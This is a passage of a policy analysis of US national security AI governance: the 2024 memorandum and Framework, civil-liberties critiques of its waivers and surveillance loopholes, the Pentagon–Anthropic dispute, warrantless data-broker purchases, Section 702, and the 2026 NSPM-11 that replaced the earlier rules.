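The Framework lists nine prohibited uses. For example, agencies may not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, and they may not remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Several bans have exceptions. Agencies may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for "a lawful and justified reason". They may use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they test it rigorously and trained staff oversee it.

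A larger group of uses is classed as "high-impact", defined much as in OMB's 2025 guidance, though the Framework also includes risks to national security and international norms. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including AI that significantly influences whether an agency labels someone a suspected terrorist. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must weigh its benefits against its risks, check the quality of its data, test it in realistic conditions, and look for unlawful discrimination. It must also train the operators, keep humans accountable for decisions, and monitor the system afterward. Agencies had 180 days to begin following these practices.

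If DHS treated the Automated Targeting System as a national security system, it would probably be high-impact, because its threat assessments can affect who enters the country. DHS would have to test whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, where applicable. But it would report the system to the president's national security adviser rather than list it in a public inventory, and it would not have to tell travelers that AI was involved.

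Each agency also needs a chief AI officer. The officer can waive any minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year, and can renew the waiver. The officer must first consult civil liberties officials or other relevant officials and find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause "exceptionally grave damage to national security", or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Patel had objected to that last standard in the 2023 OMB draft. The officer must report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The public would get only an annual count of waivers.

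### Toomey's verdict

Toomey gave his assessment on October 25 in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions. He praised several "commonsense measures", including the requirements to track AI systems, assess them for risk and bias, and appoint chief AI officers. He also welcomed some of the prohibitions, but found "glaring gaps" in independent oversight, transparency, notice and redress. The table compares what he and Patel had sought with the official texts.

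| What they sought | What the memorandum and Framework provide |
| --- | --- |
| A narrow definition with public criteria and examples | The existing statutory definition, with no examples |
| Detailed inventories, with a check on whether each system qualifies | Annual inventories of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser, with no such check |
| Mandatory declassification review | None, though agencies must publish some guidance and oversight reports as far as secrecy allows |
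| Annual public reports with error rates and numbers of people affected | Annual waiver counts and reports by internal oversight officials, with no required error rates |
| An independent oversight authority | Chief AI officers, governance boards and internal oversight officials |
| Notice and redress for individuals | Notice and appeal for federal personnel, with qualifications |

The texts support his complaint that agencies would keep "policing themselves". A chief AI officer is supposed to remove barriers to using AI, oversee compliance with the safeguards and decide on waivers. The same officer may carry out the "independent" evaluation of a system, if not directly involved in developing it, and may also chair the governance board that receives the evaluation. An officer under pressure to get a tool into service could do all of this without anyone outside the executive branch knowing.

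Toomey was also right that neither document names PCLOB. But agency civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver and its justification in their regular reports, and Toomey and Patel had noted in April that such officers already report to PCLOB. So the board could have learned of a waiver and asked about it, at least if it involved counterterrorism. Patel was waiting to see how much the reports would disclose, because earlier ones had often been "sanitized".

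He acknowledged "a handful" of transparency measures, which is fair. For example, departments had to publish any categories they added to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, though they could put some in a classified annex. An outsider would not learn from any of the measures which systems an agency had or how often those systems made mistakes. Patel added that the public could not even tell whether a given program came under the Framework or the OMB guidance.

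His claim that the memorandum was "silent" on notice and redress needs some qualification. The White House said agencies "should" consider making their oversight officials responsible for complaint procedures that include redress. It went much further for federal employees, service members and people with job offers. Agencies must notify them when AI informs an adverse employment decision, as far as law and policy allow, and give them a way to dispute it where practicable.

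Those protections help Toomey's argument because they cover decisions about access to classified information. These are national security decisions, so the drafters did not think secrecy ruled out notice in every such case. Notifying a suspect is riskier than notifying an employee, but Toomey conceded that the timing and content of notice could depend on context. Even the employees' protections are limited, because the Framework creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

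### The words "solely on"

Toomey's best example of a diluted prohibition is the one on political surveillance. The Framework bars agencies from using AI to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional and other legal rights, including free expression and assembly. Toomey objected that agencies could get around this by citing another reason, "however vague or unfounded". Patel made the same objection.

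Suppose an organizer criticizes immigration raids online and leads peaceful marches. DHS would violate the ban if it used AI to track the organizer for those reasons alone. But if an analyst adds that a stranger threw a bottle at one of the marches, or that an anonymous caller described the organizer as dangerous, DHS has a second reason, and the tracking is no longer based "solely" on protected activity. The Framework does not require the second reason to be a good one, so DHS could rely almost entirely on the organizer's politics and still comply.

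A stricter rule could ask whether the agency would have had enough reason to track the person without the protected activity. The bottle and the anonymous call would probably fail that test. Someone who had praised a terrorist group and also bought detonators would still be a legitimate target, because the purchase is enough by itself. Agencies would lose some early leads under the stricter rule, since an analyst sometimes starts with a disturbing but lawful post and only weak supporting evidence. That may be why the drafters chose "solely", but a ban worded that way would mostly catch agencies that fail to record another reason for the tracking.

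The organizer would keep some other protections. The Framework prohibits using AI to "unlawfully suppress or burden" free speech, and the Constitution still applies. The monitoring tool would probably count as high-impact too, so DHS would have to assess its risks. But that assessment would not necessarily cover the decision to track this particular person.

### More credit, and a different worry

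Some of the other experts in the Just Security collection were more favorable. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former White House official, thought the documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than they had to. He was encouraged to see any list of prohibited uses. His own earlier work for the White House, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had contained an exception for national security. He also liked that the rules were in a separate Framework, which officials could update more easily than the memorandum as technology changed. That flexibility would also let a later administration weaken the rules without going to Congress.

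Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former National Security Council lawyer, gave the administration "significant credit" but shared much of Toomey's concern about oversight. She described national security AI as a "double black box", in which agencies use opaque algorithms inside secret operations. She thought officials should therefore have to justify their decisions to people some distance from the work, and noted that the memorandum did not require any reports to Congress. She suggested that the National Security Council lead a joint review of high-impact operations, with a high bar for waivers. That would be easier to set up than Toomey and Patel's authority and would take the decision away from a single agency, but the executive branch would still be reviewing itself.

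Brandon Pugh, of the free-market R Street Institute, worried about the opposite risk, that the rules would unduly limit useful AI. Like Tseng at the Senate forum, he expected China to ignore American guardrails, and he wanted the government to keep reviewing the prohibited and high-impact categories. Reviewing them is sensible, but Pugh did not name a use that the rules would wrongly block, and the texts give agencies a lot of discretion. Agencies can use high-impact AI under certain conditions, and they can waive the minimum practices. The outright bans would be harder to avoid, but most are narrow.

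Agencies had until April 2025 to start following the Framework's minimum practices, but Biden left office in January, so nobody saw how the Framework would work under the administration that wrote it. Patel and Pugh had both warned that a new administration might not keep the policy, and President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

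## AI surveillance and the Trump administration's changes in 2025 and 2026

Months before President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum, the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which supplied it with Claude models, over who sets the limits on military AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. This chronology comes from a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

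Anthropic went to court in California and Washington, D.C. The California court granted a preliminary injunction in March, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026). In August it found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25, finding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear it. These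 cases concern how the government may treat a contractor, so they are unlikely to settle whether it may use AI to analyze bulk data about Americans.

### Congress or company policy

In March 2026 Toomey and Ashley Gorski, a senior counsel in the same ACLU project, concluded in a Guardian article that Congress, not company policy, must set the limits. That month they were also among the lawyers who filed the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) for the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit. The motion asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief supporting Anthropic. In the ACLU press release about the brief, Toomey said that Anthropic "has been right to speak out, but Congress also must step up".

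A company's terms cover only its own products, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. By May, it had agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A company also decides what its terms mean. The ACLU and CDT cited reports that Anthropic had not objected to its tools being used on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which may include Americans' communications obtained without a warrant.

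Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees about who should be responsible. He told an interviewer, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job," according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that thinks the courts have a role too. So someone can hold Toomey's position and still support Anthropic. A contract term can block some uses while Congress does nothing, but the public has no say in it and can't enforce it.

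### From phone records to a profile

The ACLU and CDT's brief explains how the government can use AI to learn much more from data it already has or can buy. The data often comes from phone apps, which record where people go and what they do online. Brokers combine those records with others and sell them. The Defense Intelligence Agency has acknowledged buying location data from American smartphones. One company sold location data to the military, some of it from a Muslim prayer app. The NSA has bought records that can reveal which websites people visit, and immigration and border agencies have bought phone location data in bulk.

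Even when a purchased location trail has no name attached, a few points are often enough to identify someone, since few people share both a home and a workplace. An analyst could identify one phone's owner by checking addresses, but AI can do this for thousands of phones and link each name to browsing records and social media posts, even though the data comes in different formats.

Software can then infer things about the person, such as a religion from weekly visits to a mosque or an illness from repeated trips to a clinic. AI can also learn what is normal and flag departures from it. Customs and Border Protection already uses a program that analyzes drivers' travel patterns and marks some vehicles as "suspicious" for agents to stop and search. These inferences can be wrong. For example, the person who visits a mosque every week might be an electrician working there. The ACLU and CDT counted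 at least 12 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after face recognition software misidentified them, twice as many as Toomey and Patel had cited in 2023.

Finally, AI makes all this easier to search. Analysts have usually needed to know which database to use and how to query it. With a language model, an official could ask in plain English which phones were at both of two protests, who owns them and what they have posted since. The ACLU and CDT wrote that AI can digest in moments what would have taken dozens of analysts weeks or months. The need for that labor used to protect people even where the law did not, because an agency had to choose whom to study. This is the brief's most persuasive point, and it doesn't depend on anyone breaking the law.

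The brief has better evidence that agencies buy data than that they use AI on it. Agency memos and letters confirm that the military buys the data. The ACLU and CDT relied mainly on the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI to show that intelligence agencies apply AI to what they collect, but that report described the agencies' goals. The evidence about border and immigration agencies is more direct and includes DHS's list of its AI uses.

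Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026)). He may be right about the Pentagon's intentions, but the law restricts surveillance less than one might expect.

### Why the government can buy data without a warrant

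The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching someone's private information. In two cases from the 1970s, *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some records that people share with a bank or phone company. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police needed a warrant to get seven days of a person's location history from a phone company.

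A week of purchased location data can reveal as much as the records in *Carpenter*. But in that case the government had compelled a company to hand over records, while a broker sells them willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that does not address purchases or national security. ODNI has suggested other ways to distinguish it, including that the seller can consent to the sale.

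Statutes leave a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when the government demands certain data from communications and computing companies, but it does not cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that FISA does not cover its purchases either. Agencies' internal rules are permissive. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans if they reasonably believe it is necessary for one of the department's functions. The manual counts information for sale as publicly available.

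The government can put people on a watchlist or arrest them, so its purchase of a dataset carries risks that an advertiser's doesn't. The agencies do have a reasonable argument, since it may seem odd to forbid American intelligence to buy what an advertiser or a foreign spy service can. But even an ODNI advisory panel accepted that the government would never have been allowed to force billions of people to carry tracking devices, although smartphones have had the same effect.

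As the ACLU describes it, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies from buying information that they would need a warrant to demand. They would need a warrant for the kind of location history at issue in *Carpenter*, even if a broker was willing to sell it. The ban would do less to limit AI analysis, which agencies could still use on public social media posts, data that never required a warrant and communications they had collected under other laws.

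The House passed a version of the bill in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it and it is not law. A broader bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was also awaiting passage in October 2026. In *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat*, Brown (2026) urged Congress to pass it to stop both data purchases and warrantless searches of Americans' communications.

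### What Section 702 adds

Section 702 gives the government the contents of people's messages, while data brokers mostly sell information about what people do. Intelligence agencies choose foreign targets abroad and require American companies to hand over the targets' calls and emails. If a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies get that message too. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Once the messages are in a database, the FBI and other agencies can search them for an American's communications without a warrant.

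AI could complicate the warrant requirement that reformers want for those searches. Analysts usually search for a name, phone number or email address. If an analyst instead asked a model to summarize every message about a certain protest, the summary might include an American nobody had searched for, and a rule that covered only searches for particular Americans might not apply.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Trump had lost much of the Democratic support for renewal by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead ODNI temporarily. Collection has continued under the surveillance court's latest annual approval, which lasts until March 17, 2027.

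In November the heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702, warning that delay put lives at risk. Some lawmakers want to do so through the annual defense bill, before a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both chambers. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports this and expects "a very different 702" if the vote waits until next year (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). EFF and more than 25 other groups opposed adding Section 702 to the defense bill and asked for a warrant requirement and an end to government purchases from data brokers. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill.

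The letter combined two legally separate problems. An agency doesn't need Section 702 to buy location data, and a warrant rule for Section 702 wouldn't stop such purchases. Supporters of the program can fairly argue that foreign intelligence collection should not lapse because of a dispute over data brokers. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, nevertheless wanted Congress to close both gaps before any renewal. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026), Scott connects the two through AI, which the government wants to apply to both kinds of data. Combining them also makes tactical sense, because the government badly wants Section 702 back and has little reason to ask for a law on data purchases.

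### The watchdog's report

In April 2026, PCLOB published a staff report largely favorable to Section 702. The staff found that the program remained valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also said that information from the program, including from approved searches for Americans' data, had helped diplomats negotiate the return of American hostages.

PCLOB's staff worried that the FBI might now be searching too little, and warned that failing to run appropriate searches "could lead to a failure to identify threats". Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* mentions no case in which this happened. The FBI's searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. ODNI called the 2025 increase slight, although it was about a third. The decline since 2022 might also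 mean that many of the earlier searches were unnecessary. The FBI has admitted to improper searches, including for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests.

Critics objected to the report's source as much as to its findings. Beth Williams, PCLOB's only remaining member, had served in Trump's first administration. Kia Hamadanchy, a senior policy counsel at the ACLU, said the report "should not be taken seriously". A PCLOB spokesperson replied that the board had adopted its rules for working without a quorum while it still had one, in October 2024.

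The report may be legitimate under those rules, but they don't make up for the missing members. The finding that Section 702 is useful is plausible, and the government says more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it. It is harder to judge how much would be lost if officials needed a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about Americans. A dissenting member with access to classified records would have been most useful on that question.

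### The 2026 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", including the Framework. The table compares the two policies.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum and Framework | 2026 memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | Nine, several with exceptions | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
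| High-impact uses | Listed, with minimum practices | No list |
| Testing | Included checks for unlawful discrimination | Covers reliability, security and control, with no mention of discrimination |
| Who is responsible | Agency heads, chief AI officers, governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Public reporting | Annual waiver counts and some guidance | None required in the memorandum itself |

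Agencies must still test their AI, be able to monitor and correct it, and use it consistently with the Constitution and privacy law. But the ban on unlawful surveillance mostly repeats existing law, which officials can interpret in secret. The ACLU and CDT pointed out that the government had justified the bulk collection of phone records by secretly treating nearly all of them as "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations.

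An organizer who criticizes immigration raids would lose even the weak protection of the Framework's ban on tracking people "based solely on" protected speech. The 2026 memorandum bans using AI to censor the organizer, but it bans using AI to watch them only if the surveillance is unlawful or unauthorized.

The memorandum leaves enforcement to the chain of command. It provides for no outside reviewer and, like the Framework, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An agency head who approves a questionable program is also responsible for ensuring that it respects civil liberties.

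More safeguards could come from a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems. The memorandum gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue one. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with the 2025 OMB guidance for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". Toomey asked for something similar in 2023, when he wanted the civilian rules to be the baseline. If the policy follows those rules closely, it could restore impact assessments and some human review. But the civilian rules no longer require notice, and "to the extent appropriate" leaves room for large exceptions. The policy and a classified annex were due in early September, and the policy does not appear to be public.

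### The rule against disabling AI

The memorandum is stricter with AI companies. Agencies must ensure that no company is able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that the military depends on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report them to the White House.

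This rule has a sensible purpose, since a soldier should not lose a targeting or translation system during an operation because a company changed its mind. But it also removes a way to stop misuse. A company that learned an agency was using its model to profile American protesters could not shut off access, and would have to complain, sue, or wait for the contract to end. The rule does not clearly forbid a contract term in which the government promises not to use the model for domestic surveillance, since such a promise would not let the company shut off access. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" would remove that promise too.

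The White House said the 2024 memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Buying from several vendors is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on one, but that risk does not explain why the government had to drop the list of prohibited uses or the checks for discrimination. The White House fact sheet gives no example of a useful system that those safeguards delayed.

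### Reactions to the memorandum

Toomey does not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 memorandum. His colleague Chad Marlow testified for the ACLU on a related subject in September, telling a Senate subcommittee that investment money and AI had driven the rapid spread of license plate readers, which track drivers who are not suspected of a crime (Marlow, 2026, *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*).

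The criticism closest to Toomey's earlier arguments came from EPIC. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) faults the administration for mentioning rights but giving agencies little guidance on how to protect them. It also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The wording matters for AI used in immigration because many of the people affected are not citizens.

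Two former officials were more positive. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, saw "more continuity than change" because both memorandums hold humans responsible for military AI. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the new one required both speed and safeguards (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Their assessments apply better to weapons and testing than to surveillance, where specific prohibitions have disappeared. Horowitz also doubted whether people would trust this White House to carry out the policy.

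Nguyen agreed with Toomey that Congress should set the limits. He proposed writing the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the defense and intelligence bills, which would make the ban harder for a later president to drop. But if Congress copied the memorandum's wording, agencies could keep buying Americans' location data and analyzing it with AI, because current law does not clearly forbid either.
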